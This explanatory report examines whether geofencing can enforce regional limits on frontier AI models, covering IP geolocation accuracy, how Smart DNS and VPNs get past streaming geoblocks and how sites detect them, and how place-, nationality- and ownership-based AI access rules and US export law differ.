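# Can geofencing enforce regional limits on access to frontier AI models?

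## How an online service works out where a user is

Geofencing is the practice of allowing or blocking an internet connection based on where it appears to come from. Streaming services use it to show films only in countries where they hold the rights, and shops and banks use it to block customers they cannot or will not serve. The companies that run frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, also have regional limits, which bar people or companies tied to certain countries from using their services. Some of these limits are the companies' own terms, and others come from governments. Geofencing is the obvious way to enforce them, but television viewers have been getting around geofences for years with cheap VPN subscriptions, so one might argue that limits on AI access must fail too.

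Whether the argument works depends partly on what a website can learn about a visitor's location, and that turns out to be rather little.

### One request, from browser to server

When someone types example.com into a browser, the browser first needs the site's IP address, the number the internet uses to deliver data to a machine (or to a household of machines behind one router). It gets the address from the Domain Name System (DNS), which *Holes in the Geofence* (Fainchtein, Aviv and colleagues, 2020) describes as a distributed database linking names to addresses.

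The browser sends the domain name to a resolver, a server that looks up IP addresses for users. The user's internet provider usually runs it, though anyone can switch to another, such as Google's. If the resolver has a recent answer stored, it returns that. If not, it queries other servers until it reaches the authoritative name server, whose records the site's owner controls. Ordinary DNS has no authentication, so the browser generally can't check the answer. If a resolver returned the address of a different machine, the browser would connect to that machine instead.

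Next the browser opens a connection to the address it has received. Every packet of data carries the sender's address as well as the destination's, so that the server can reply. The sender's address is the only location evidence a server gets from every visitor, logged in or not.

The two ends then set up encryption using a protocol called TLS. The site's name is still sent unencrypted at the start, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). The field exists because a single server often hosts many sites and can't present the right certificate until it receives the name of the one the visitor wants. Fainchtein and colleagues cite a finding that 99% of TLS connections include this field. A machine in the middle of the route can therefore read the site's name and forward the traffic there, without being able to read anything else.

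That is slowly changing. *RFC 9849*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, sets out a standard for encrypting the opening message, including the site name. The internet's standards body adopted it in March 2026, according to *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues. In their scan of 13.4 million domains, 8.2% already offered the feature by February 2025, and 99.99% of those did so through a single company, Cloudflare. Encrypting the name hides the destination from onlookers but doesn't change the sender's address, which the server still needs.

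### From an address to a place

An IP address does not contain a location, so specialist companies infer one, a process known as IP geolocation, and sell the results as databases. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) lists the usual sources as regional registry records, data on how networks route traffic to one another, geofeeds (lists of address locations published by network operators) and measurements of network delay. Much of the country-level information comes from the registry records, because registries assign addresses in large blocks to internet providers, and most providers serve one country.

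Network delay helps locate a machine because signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 204 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If an address replies to a probe after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the machine is within 1,020 kilometres of the one that sent the probe. Probes from several known places each give a circle, and the machine must be in the smaller area where the circles overlap. The method can prove that a claimed location is false but not that it is true, and a slow reply rules out very little because congestion may have caused the delay.

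Marques and Gasser used this to audit four popular databases. They took about 2.3 billion measurements from a worldwide network of volunteer-hosted probes in the first half of 2026 and checked whether each database's estimates were physically possible. On the last day of the period, the country estimates were possible for 94% to 99% of addresses in the older numbering system, IPv4, and 81% to 89% in the newer one, IPv6. The sample leaned towards routers and hosting equipment rather than home users. Marques and Gasser both work for IPinfo, whose database ranked first in the audit.

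A more direct test uses connections whose true location is known. For *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) collected 37,302 observations of such connections in 175 countries, from the same network of probes and from schools with GPS coordinates on record. All four databases gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. The mistakes clustered in unusual parts of the network. For example, two databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

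Accuracy is lower for locations within a country than for the country itself, and the drop is largest on mobile networks. The two studies covered the same four companies, but sometimes different editions of their products.

| Database | Nabi and colleagues: median error, fixed lines | Nabi and colleagues: median error, mobile | Marques and Gasser: country physically possible, IPv4 | Marques and Gasser: country physically possible, IPv6 |
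|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB-IP | 16 km | 207 km | 95.8% | 80.7% |
| IP2Location | 3 km | 186 km | 94.2% | 81.5% |
| IPinfo | 8 km | 179 km | 98.7% | 89.0% |
| MaxMind | 13 km | 204 km | 93.6% | 81.5% |

The mobile figures arise because a database gives one location to a whole range of addresses. About 70% of the mobile ranges that Nabi and colleagues examined covered users more than 100 kilometres apart, so no single location could be right for everyone in such a range.

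The vendors' own claims are roughly in line with this. MaxMind's *Geolocation accuracy* puts the accuracy of the company's products at 99.8% for countries, about 80% for American states and 66% for American cities, counting anything within 50 kilometres as correct. City accuracy varies widely between countries. MaxMind's *GeoIP® accuracy comparison for locations worldwide* puts the share of addresses correctly located within 50 kilometres at 99% for Singapore, 67% for China and 29% for Hong Kong, where the database gives no city for the other 71%. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested databases on servers whose locations were known and found that the best one got the city right 78.3% of the time.

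The databases work well for rules about whole countries. Their poor accuracy at the city level matters mainly when a rule covers only part of a country, such as Crimea.

### The network exit and the person

All of these accuracy figures describe people who are not trying to hide their location. Nabi and colleagues threw out any address that turned up in more than one place, to remove VPNs (services that carry a user's traffic through a server elsewhere) and other shared connections. MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy* claims more than 99% accuracy at country level, "especially when excluding VPN usage". Excluding VPNs is a reasonable way to test a database, but it makes the results a poor guide to how well a geofence will work against someone with a motive to get past it.

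A geolocation database locates the point where a user's traffic leaves a network and joins the open internet. For a home broadband line, that point is close to the user. For a phone, it may be a carrier's equipment in another city. An employee working from home through a company network may appear to be wherever the company's connection is. A VPN user appears to be at the VPN's server, which can be on another continent. The database may be correct about where the server is, but the website is wrong if it treats that as the user's location.

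Relays that let users choose a country defeat a country check, but some relays don't. MaxMind notes that Apple's iCloud Private Relay replaces a user's IP address with one from the same general region, so the check still works.

### How a geofence acts on the address

The usual geofence looks up the connecting IP address in a geolocation database, then admits or refuses the visitor. Many sites leave this to a content delivery network, a company whose servers relay pages from a site to its visitors. *403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) describes how Cloudflare, one of the largest, lets customers write rules based on address, country or network. A refused visitor may get an error page, perhaps with the standard code 403 ("Forbidden") or 451 ("Unavailable For Legal Reasons"), or may get no response at all.

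A site can also restrict access earlier, when a user's device looks up the site's address. Its name server can answer queries differently depending on their source. Sites ordinarily use this to direct people to a nearby copy, but the server can also give some users no answer or a useless one. *ICLab* (2019), a project that measures internet censorship, once found that netflix.com resolved to a reserved address, which leads to no public website, when the query came through a particular VPN server in the United States.

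DNS blocking is a weak barrier on its own. The name server normally receives the query from the resolver, not the user, and a user who gets the correct address from a different resolver can connect as usual unless the site checks again at the connection. A research summary by Lantern, drawing on a 2023 study by Ramesh and colleagues, reports that 286 of the 10,000 most popular domains blocked Russia in May 2022. Of these, 68 refused visitors at the DNS stage, and 29 refused them both there and when they tried to connect.

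### How common geoblocking is

Geoblocking, the refusal of visitors based on their location, affects many countries, but relatively few sites block each one, except for countries under sanctions. McDonald and colleagues ran the first global study of it in 2018, testing about 8,000 of the most popular sites from 177 countries. The median country was blocked by 3 of these sites. By comparison, 71 blocked Syria, 67 blocked Iran, and 66 each blocked Cuba and Sudan, while 11 blocked China and 10 blocked Russia. In a wider sample of less popular sites that used one of three large content delivery or hosting services, 4.4% blocked at least one country.

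Cloudflare's big customers are far more likely to block countries than its small ones. Cloudflare gave McDonald and colleagues a snapshot of its customers' rules from July 2018, in which 37% of the domains on its top-tier "enterprise" accounts blocked at least one country, against about 2% of domains overall. The enterprise accounts blocked North Korea most often. Because hardly anyone there has internet access, the researchers conclude that the motive must be compliance with sanctions and not fear of abuse.

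Those counts are probably low, because the study counted only pages that openly announced a geographic block. *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2024) looked for refusals at every stage of a connection, using a single home line in Cuba in May 2023. It started with 10,093 domains, of which 6,396 were reachable from Britain and the United States. Of those, 546, or about 8.5%, refused access from Cuba. The list included around 90 extra sites that Cubans had reported as blocked, which pushes the figure up slightly. Most of the 546 returned an error page, while 97 failed at the connection and 37 at the DNS look-up. Only about one in eight told the visitor why. The two studies cannot establish how much of the rise from 66 sites reflects more blocking and how much reflects a broader search.

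Apps seem more likely to be unavailable in some countries. Ablove and colleagues cite a study of Google's app store in which 64.6% of 5,684 apps were unavailable in at least one of 26 countries.

Much of this blocking goes further than the law requires. Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, three members of the Cuba team, argue in *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (2024) that websites find it hard to work out how sanctions apply to digital services, and choose to block risky countries altogether. A company in that position wants to lower its legal risk and may not much mind if a few determined Cubans get in. Some evidently do, since nine of the ten Cuban internet users the team questioned, a technically skilled group, said they used tools to get round the blocks.

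### The argument against limits on AI access

The case for thinking that AI companies cannot keep anyone out by region can now be put in four steps.

1. Geofences judge a user by network address.
2. Cheap relays change that address.
3. Limits on AI access rest on the same check.
4. Therefore those limits cannot be enforced.

A geofence usually locates users by IP address, and users can make their traffic appear to come from an address in another country. VPNs do this, and so does Smart DNS, a service that answers look-ups for blocked sites with the address of its own proxy inside the permitted region. Fainchtein and colleagues found Smart DNS on sale under 25 brand names, usually for less than a VPN. Several of the brands appeared to belong to the same company, and two claimed more than a million users each. Websites try to identify and block the proxies' addresses, so a changed address doesn't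 guarantee access. Still, a sound case for regional limits on AI should accept that people can get around a location check this way.

The dispute is about the third step and the word "enforced". The third step would be true if an AI company looked only at where a connection came from, but a company can also ask for a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity, and a VPN changes none of these. Some rules also concern something other than place. If a rule bars a company because of who owns it, even a genuine address in a permitted country does not exempt it.

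If enforcing a limit means keeping out most of the people it covers, or making large-scale use expensive and likely to end in a closed account, then the existence of cheap relays does not settle whether geofencing can do it. That depends on how many people get through, how much they can use the model, and how long they keep their access. On the strictest reading, a limit is enforced only if nobody in a barred country ever gets an answer from the model. One person with a working relay is then enough to show that the limit has failed, but hardly any rule is enforced by that standard.

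## How Smart DNS gets past a streaming block, and how it is caught

The claim that cheap relays defeat location checks is based largely on the experience of streaming services. Netflix, Hulu and their rivals buy the rights to a film country by country and check each viewer's IP address to comply with those contracts. A VPN gets past the check by routing all of a viewer's traffic through another country. Smart DNS reroutes only the traffic that needs to look foreign, which makes it cheap to run and easy for the customer to forget about, but it leaves a trace that a VPN doesn't.

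Much of what is publicly known about Smart DNS services comes from the first academic study of them, by Fainchtein and colleagues. They found 25 brands through ordinary Google searches, traced them to 12 countries, including Moldova and Hong Kong, and probed them for more than ten months, largely in 2019. They examined 15 of the brands most closely. A typical subscription cost about $5 a month.

Outsiders can't directly check the two brands' claims of more than a million users each, but the researchers estimated user numbers for six other brands. They measured how often one of a brand's resolvers had to fetch a fresh record for google.com, then divided that rate by 2.63 lookups an hour, the average for one user. The estimates ranged from about 700 to 15,600 users per resolver. A brand usually runs several resolvers, so the biggest sellers could have a million users, but the estimates don't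 prove it.

### Registration and the altered answer

A Smart DNS customer opens an account, registers their home IP address with the seller, and sets their device to use the seller's DNS resolver, without installing anything. The seller has to recognise customers by IP address because DNS has no log-in and encryption hides cookies from the seller's proxy.

From then on, the device sends every DNS lookup to the seller's resolver. The resolver answers most of them correctly, but for a site on the seller's list, it returns the address of one of the seller's proxies in a country where that site is available.

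Suppose a viewer in Portugal wants a film from films.example, which serves only the United States. The viewer's home address is 203.0.113.25 and the site's server is at 192.0.2.10. (All the addresses here are invented.) The seller's resolver answers the look-up with 198.51.100.7, a proxy in the United States, and the following happens:

1. The browser connects to 198.51.100.7. Its opening message includes the name films.example, unencrypted, in the SNI field.
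2. The proxy reads the name. It needs to, because the same proxy may also serve customers of Netflix, Hulu and ESPN. It then opens its own connection to 192.0.2.10.
3. The site looks up 198.51.100.7 in its geolocation database, finds an American address and admits the visitor.
4. The proxy passes data back and forth without changing it.

The browser and the site set up encryption with each other through the proxy, so the browser receives the site's genuine certificate and shows no warning. The proxy cannot read the viewer's password or the film. If it altered any of the data, the connection would fail.

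A web page also pulls in images, scripts and adverts from other domain names, but the seller only needs to relay the objects that take part in the location check. One service that relayed Netflix saved some bandwidth by leaving out an advertising object on Netflix's pages. Separating the objects can be awkward, though. Netflix ran one of its checks on a server belonging to Akamai, a large content delivery network, under a domain name that many unrelated sites also used. To get past that check, a seller had to relay everything under the name, and Fainchtein and colleagues found one service relaying parts of Honda's website.

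Big sites routinely give different users different addresses, so an unfamiliar address was not enough to identify a proxy. The researchers first collected genuine answers from more than 32,000 look-ups through Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers, and from volunteers' probes around the world. They then tried the suspicious addresses from two machines, only one of which was registered with the seller. A genuine web server should respond to both, while a proxy should reject the unregistered machine. This test confirmed 54 proxies at five services, with more than half of the proxies in the United States, Britain and India.

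The method misses any proxy that serves people who haven't paid. At three of eight services, every proxy the researchers tested relayed encrypted traffic for anyone.

### How a VPN differs

A VPN customer deliberately starts a program that encrypts the device's traffic and sends it to the VPN company's server, and can usually see an icon while the program is on. Smart DNS has no switch or icon, and Fainchtein and colleagues suspect that many customers forget about it and keep sending the seller a list of every site they visit. Smart DNS also adds no encryption, so the customer's internet provider can still see the names of those sites.

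Smart DNS can slow ordinary browsing, although sellers and customers tend to describe it as the faster option. One service, which relayed all traffic, made Facebook's front page take 79% longer to load than with the researchers' local resolver. Another slowed Reddit by 128% without relaying its traffic. Reddit's front page had more than 180 embedded objects, and the look-ups went to a distant resolver. Smart DNS could plausibly be faster for video, since most of a customer's traffic takes no detour and a film probably needs few look-ups once it has started, but the researchers timed web pages and did not test video quality.

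The main difference for a site trying to catch the relay is that a VPN normally diverts all of a user's traffic, while Smart DNS can divert only connections that begin with a DNS look-up.

### Two addresses in one session

A site can exploit this by making the browser connect without a look-up. Web pages normally refer to an image by the name of the server that holds it, but they can give the server's IP address instead. The seller's resolver then cannot substitute a proxy, and the browser connects straight from the viewer's home.

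In the Portuguese example, films.example puts a tiny image on its page and gives the image's address as 192.0.2.10. It adds a tag, say 8841, to match the request for the image with the request for the page. Its log would show the following for three viewers.

| Viewer | Address requesting the page | Address requesting the image |
|---|---|---|
| At home in the United States, no relay | 198.51.100.80 (US) | 198.51.100.80 (US) |
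| In Portugal, using Smart DNS | 198.51.100.7 (US) | 203.0.113.25 (Portugal) |
| In Portugal, using a VPN | 198.51.100.9 (US) | 198.51.100.9 (US) |

A Smart DNS viewer appears to be in two countries within about a second. This one visit reveals the viewer's real address and the address of a proxy, which the site's operator can block for everyone. If the viewer has logged in, the operator can also identify the account and warn, suspend or close it.

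Fainchtein and colleagues tried the test on themselves. They subscribed to a service that relays traffic to every site, so they could use their own web server in place of the streaming company's. Their page included an image linked by IP address instead of domain name. The server's log recorded the proxy's address for the page and their own computer's address for the image.

The experiment covered one service and one set of machines, with no streaming company involved. The result should still hold for other sellers, because the test relies on the feature that defines Smart DNS. The researchers think a seller is unlikely to find a way around the test.

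They also argue that the test would end what they call "whack-a-mole", in which a streaming company finds and blocks a proxy's address and the seller moves to a new one. The seller has the advantage, because most proxies run on rented cloud servers, whose addresses are easy to change, and the business earns enough to afford it. The researchers estimate that a server costing about $10 a month could carry high-quality video for 150 customers at once, who would bring in about $750 at $4.99 each. With the image test, the site no longer has to search for proxies, because it detects each one the first time a customer uses it. The researchers say a site could use the test to "entirely eliminate the utility" of Smart DNS.

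The test would need some tuning. A page loaded over an encrypted connection should load its images the same way, so the site needs a certificate for a numerical address, which few certificate companies issued when the study came out. Honest viewers can also show two addresses, such as when a phone switches from Wi-Fi to the mobile network while loading a page. The researchers suggest treating a session as suspicious when the two addresses belong to entirely different networks, but that rule would still flag the phone. A site would probably want to see several mismatches, or addresses in two different countries, before closing anyone's account.

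A VPN passes the image test because it carries all of the user's traffic, so both requests reach the site from the same address. To catch a VPN by address, a site has to know that the server belongs to one, which means it must keep track of VPN addresses. Most Smart DNS sellers in the study also sold VPNs. A streaming company that adopted the image test might therefore push some customers from Smart DNS to VPNs without losing any foreign viewers.

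A streaming company can also find a seller's customers without waiting for them to visit. It sends the seller's resolver look-ups for made-up names under the streaming company's own domain, each with a forged sender address. If the address belongs to a customer, the resolver replies with a proxy's address and sends no query to the streaming company's name server. Otherwise it does a real look-up, and the query arrives there. Checking every IPv4 address would take about five weeks at the speed of the researchers' university resolver. A seller can prevent this by doing the real look-up for customers too and discarding the answer, but the streaming company can then count the queries to see how heavily people are using the service.

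### Signed look-ups and encrypted site names

Smart DNS works because browsers generally can't verify the address they receive and the site's name travels unencrypted. Both are old weaknesses of the internet, and engineers have designed a fix for each.

The remedy for unverified addresses is DNSSEC, which lets a site's owner digitally sign its DNS records so that a device that checks the signature can detect an altered answer. Fainchtein and colleagues call Smart DNS entirely incompatible with DNSSEC, but DNSSEC adoption is low. In 2025, about 7% of domains had signed records, and 36% of users' look-ups went through a resolver that checks signatures, according to figures CircleID takes from APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026).

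The checks behind the 36% figure don't stop Smart DNS, because they happen at the resolver, and a Smart DNS customer has replaced that resolver with one that alters answers on purpose. To stop it, the device itself would have to check the signature and refuse to connect if the signature was wrong. The 7% figure may also grow slowly. Several national domains, including Switzerland's and Sweden's, have automated part of the work, but APNIC notes that generic domains such as .com can't do so without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. The .com domain alone holds 42% of the world's domain names, including Netflix's and Hulu's.

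Encrypted Client Hello, the new standard for hiding the site's name, looks like a bigger threat. A proxy that can't read the name doesn't know where to send the traffic. When Fainchtein and colleagues checked in May 2020, none of the main browsers had an earlier version of the feature switched on by default. Feisty Duck's *ECH is done but can we make it work* reports that the major browsers now support the new standard. Servers are further behind because OpenSSL, the encryption software on most of them, gained support only in version 4.0, and upgrades take time.

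However, a browser needs a key from the site before it can encrypt the site's name, and it gets that key through DNS. *Bootstrapping TLS Encrypted ClientHello with DNS Service Bindings* (Schwartz, Bishop and Nygren) defines the DNS record that holds the key and warns that a hostile resolver can always refuse to supply it. A Smart DNS seller runs the resolver, so it can withhold the key. The browser may then never learn that the site supports this encryption, and so send the name unencrypted.

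A site could respond by accepting only connections with an encrypted name, but that would shut out every device that doesn't support the feature, probably including a lot of older televisions. It also might not be enough, because whoever controls the DNS answers can give out a different address for each name, as Rescorla and colleagues point out. A proxy with one address per site could then identify the destination from the address the browser contacted, without reading the name.

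Both technologies are meant to protect users from being deceived, but a Smart DNS customer has paid for the deception and can switch off anything that runs on their own device. By 2020, for example, Firefox was sending its look-ups to Cloudflare by default, which bypasses a Smart DNS resolver, but only for people who kept the default setting. The image test is more useful to a streaming company because the evidence is recorded in the company's own log.

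### What customers think they are buying

Smart DNS customers know that it unblocks television but have only a vague understanding of the rest. Fainchtein, Aviv and Sherr (2022) surveyed 63 people for *User Perceptions of the Privacy and Usability of Smart DNS*, recruiting them through Reddit and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They left five out of the counts, mostly because those people had named companies that sold only VPNs. Of the remaining 58, 33 were under 25, and the researchers don't treat the group as representative of all users.

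Most users wanted to reach blocked content, but 12 gave privacy, anonymity or security as their main goal, none of which Smart DNS improves. Of 58 users, 48 believed it made their browsing more secure, 50 believed it made their browsing more private, and 26 thought it encrypted their traffic. Only 28 understood that it relayed just some of their traffic. People who could explain how DNS works seemed no more sceptical.

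Respondents most often chose a seller on price, which 24 ranked first and 52 ranked in their top three. Another 21 answers to a separate question said Smart DNS was faster or lighter than the alternatives. These are casual users who want a cheap product that works without fuss. A fair number might give up if it began to fail often, though this is a guess because the survey didn't ask.

Few of them felt guilty about using Smart DNS. Forty-two thought it was ethical and 31 thought it was legal, although 17 said they didn't know the law. Five pointed out that they were still paying the streaming company. One dissenter argued, in effect, that the money was going to the wrong company, since another company might have bought the rights to the same series in the viewer's country.

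### Why a streaming service may tolerate some leakage

There is little evidence about what streaming companies do against relays. Fainchtein and colleagues found that companies blocked some Smart DNS proxies but not others, which suggests they were using lists of addresses. The researchers also say that many companies had tried to crack down on Smart DNS, "perhaps using the technique we describe". Smart DNS should have stopped working on the site of any company that fully adopted the image test, but in 2019 streaming was still by far the most common use of the services the researchers measured.

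Strict blocking can harm honest customers. Some live inside the permitted country but have an IP address that the database places elsewhere, so they lose access to films they have paid for. There seems to be no good count of these customers. In measurements by Nabi and colleagues, databases got the country wrong less than 1% of the time, but for a service with 100 million households, even a 0.5% error rate would affect 500,000 homes. Blocking a VPN's addresses also affects people who use it for privacy or work and have never left the country.

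The company's gain from stricter blocking is less obvious. It blocks viewers mainly because its licence covers only certain countries. A foreign viewer who gets past the block is usually a paying subscriber, and most of the harm falls on whoever holds the rights in that viewer's country. The streaming company has to do enough to satisfy the studios that license its films, but doing more would cost it money and annoy its own customers. This is an inference from the incentives, as licensing contracts are usually confidential and some may require stricter blocking.

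European copyright law now also tolerates imperfect blocks, at least in one setting. In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a free scholarly edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts, which are out of copyright in Belgium but partly protected in the Netherlands until 2037. The publishers blocked Dutch visitors by location, and the copyright holder objected that visitors could get round the block with a VPN. According to the court's *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026), a state-of-the-art block can still count as effective. If a block falls short of that standard, the website's operator is responsible, not the VPN company.

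Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* describes how the court weighs what the technology can do, what it costs and whether a less restrictive measure would protect the copyright holder about as well. Publishers don't have to choose the system that is hardest to evade, but they do need some technical barrier. The court held that asking visitors to declare which country they are in doesn't count, because it relies on honesty.

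A streaming company might not get the same treatment. The judges were protecting people's right to read works that are free in their own country, which gives little support to a commercial film service. A subscription service also holds payment details, which a free website doesn't. And the judgment leaves national courts to decide what "state of the art" means, so a cheap, reliable test could become part of the standard.

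### Does Smart DNS routinely defeat streaming blocks?

Smart DNS worked, in the everyday sense, when these studies took place. A customer with no technical skill could pay about $5 a month and expect to watch foreign television. In the 2022 user study, 54 of the 58 people counted said they trusted their provider to get them past blocks. However, satisfied customers are not a neutral sample, and neither study measured how often an attempt succeeded. By 2022, three of the brands that participants had used seemed to have gone out of business, including one of the two that had claimed a million users, but the researchers don't say why.

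A streaming company can catch Smart DNS in a single visit, using ordinary web technology, by comparing the addresses of a visitor's connections. The method works against sites that check each address separately. Companies that still let it through may have decided that blocking a handful of proxies was enough for the studios, or that the risk of locking out honest subscribers was too high. A company with more to lose from foreign users could decide differently.

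VPNs are harder to catch than Smart DNS because a VPN user shows the same foreign address for every request. To catch them, a site needs either a good list of VPN servers or evidence from outside the connection, such as the customer's account details.

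## What the rules on AI access restrict: place, nationality or ownership

Some of the most important rules on frontier models depend on a user's nationality, who owns their employer or what they want the model for. A geofence cannot determine any of these, even if the AI company has a perfect list of VPN servers and knows which country every user is in.

### Four kinds of limit

A limit on place bars people from using a service while they are in a certain country. A limit on nationality depends on citizenship, so it still applies when people travel or move. A limit on ownership applies to a company based on who owns or controls it, wherever it operates. A limit on purpose forbids certain uses, such as designing weapons, whoever the user is.

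Each kind of restriction requires different evidence. The examples in the table come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and from the US government.

| What the rule depends on | Example | Evidence needed | What an IP address reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Anthropic does not allow people to use its models in China | Where the user is | The country where the user's traffic joins the open internet |
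| Nationality | A June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models | A passport or similar document | At most a hint |
| Ownership | Anthropic bars companies with majority Chinese ownership | Company and shareholder records | Sometimes the name of the company that runs the network |
| Purpose | Conditions on US chip sales to China forbid military and weapons uses | What the customer does with the product | Usually nothing |

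Governments and AI companies often care most about what a model will be used for. They worry that it will help a foreign military, or that a rival will use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Use is hard to check in advance, so rule-makers rely on facts that are easier to establish. A company's ownership is a rough guide to what it might do with a model, its location to its ownership, and its IP address to its location.

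For users who don't hide their location, the IP address is probably the most reliable of these indicators, since geolocation databases rarely get the country wrong. The others can mislead even when customers are open about their identity and location.

### Hard cases

The next table checks six users against three tests: a geofence that blocks connections from China, Anthropic's terms, and the June 2026 order as Anthropic described it. None of the individuals works for a Chinese-owned company.

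| User | Geofence blocking China | Anthropic's terms | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen studying in Boston | Admits | Allowed | Barred |
| American visiting Shanghai | Refuses | Barred | Allowed |
| The same American, using a VPN server in Los Angeles | Admits | Barred | Allowed |
| German working in Berlin | Admits | Allowed | Barred |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Admits | Barred | Barred, except for any American staff |
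| Shanghai office of an American company | Refuses | Barred | Depends on each employee's nationality |

The geofence gives the same result as Anthropic's terms in four of the six cases. It fails on the VPN user, a well-known weakness, and on the Singapore subsidiary, which it locates correctly even though the terms don't decide that case by location.

Geofencing does much worse at carrying out the order. It admits the student and the German, whom the order barred, and refuses the American in Shanghai, whom the order did not bar, unless she hides her location.

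Even a limit on place needs some interpretation. A geofence will refuse a Londoner who is spending a week in Beijing, although a company might care more about where its customers live. Governments also define territories in their own ways, and US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China but lists Macau separately. A geofence can easily apply that distinction because geolocation databases have separate codes for Hong Kong and Macau.

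### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already barred use in certain regions, including China, before it added its ownership rule in September 2025. Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from those regions had kept using its models, partly through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

Anthropic's rule bars any organisation, wherever it operates, whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic doesn't permit its products. This includes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such jurisdictions.

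Indirect ownership can be hard to count. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60% of a start-up in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the start-up, well short of a majority. But it still controls the start-up through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement gives no formula for calculating indirect ownership. The start-up would probably be barred anyway, because the rule covers control as well as majority ownership.

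The 50% test does not depend on the nationality of individual owners. If a Chinese citizen living in Singapore owns all of a software business there, the business passes because no company headquartered in China owns any of it. The broader wording about control might still cover the business if, for example, the owner took instructions from a Chinese company.

Anthropic justifies the rule mainly by arguing that companies under Chinese control may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. A subsidiary abroad could therefore use Claude to build products that end up serving the Chinese military. Anthropic also says such companies could use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American ones. So the rule has a commercial benefit for Anthropic as well as a security purpose, though the company also loses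 paying customers.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

Other American AI companies set different limits. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies. Constantin (2026) reported this in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, drawing on a *Financial Times* investigation published that July.

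The Pentagon has put all three parent companies on a list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The list mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not forbid American companies from selling to listed firms. Constantin describes the AI sales as entirely legal.

Chinese-owned subsidiaries in Singapore are a useful case for judging geofences because they don't have to evade one. They connect from Singapore, and the geolocation database correctly places them there. OpenAI and Google seem to treat them as Singaporean customers, while Anthropic's rule would treat them as Chinese. To adopt Anthropic's policy, OpenAI would have to find out who owns its customers, and better geolocation wouldn't help with that.

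Business use also weakens the link between a connection and a person. Companies usually reach a model through an API, which takes requests from software rather than from a person at a web page. The AI provider sees the address of the customer's server. If a company in Singapore builds an internal tool on a model and lets colleagues in Hangzhou use it, all the requests can still come from Singapore. This example describes how APIs work in general and is not an allegation about these three companies.

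US law treats the same subsidiaries differently when they seek chips. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The requirement also covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirmed this on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the need for guidance to industry confusion after BIS stopped enforcing a different set of chip rules.

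As a result, in July 2026 an American company needed a licence to send advanced chips to Alibaba's Singapore unit, but could sell it access to a frontier model running on thousands of such chips without one.

BIS has tried a wider ownership rule too. Its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign business at least 50% owned by them. BIS soon suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal in which China suspended export controls on rare earths. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), the suspension was scheduled to end on 9 November 2026. The rule's threshold is slightly lower than Anthropic's, which is more than 50%. A joint venture owned equally by a blacklisted Chinese company and a foreign partner would fall under the Affiliates Rule but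 would not be restricted under Anthropic's numerical test.

### What US law counts as an export

Export law developed to control things that move. Sending an item out of the United States is an export. Sending an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its use or user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer.

When someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law also treats the release as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows controlled manufacturing plans to a visiting colleague from India, that counts as an export to India. BIS's regulations don't treat permanent residents of the United States or refugees as foreign nationals for this purpose.

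None of these categories fits a conversation with an AI model very well. The user sends a request to the AI company's server, which runs the model and returns text. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that it needs to run, stay on the server, so the user never receives a copy of the model.

In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its export rules don't cover providing computing power over the internet, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a related position on software. Letting people abroad use a program kept on an American server is not an export, provided that they can't download the program and don't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

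On that reasoning, ordinary use of Claude or ChatGPT from abroad is not an export of the model. The exception for controlled technology could still matter, because a model can write code and explain engineering problems, and some of its answers might contain information that US law restricts. A spreadsheet program hosted in 2009 was unlikely to produce such information. But the law would then apply to the particular answer, which would not by itself justify treating every conversation with a foreigner as an export.

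#### The control on model weights

The US government briefly had a rule about the models themselves. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, whose developers don't publish the weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

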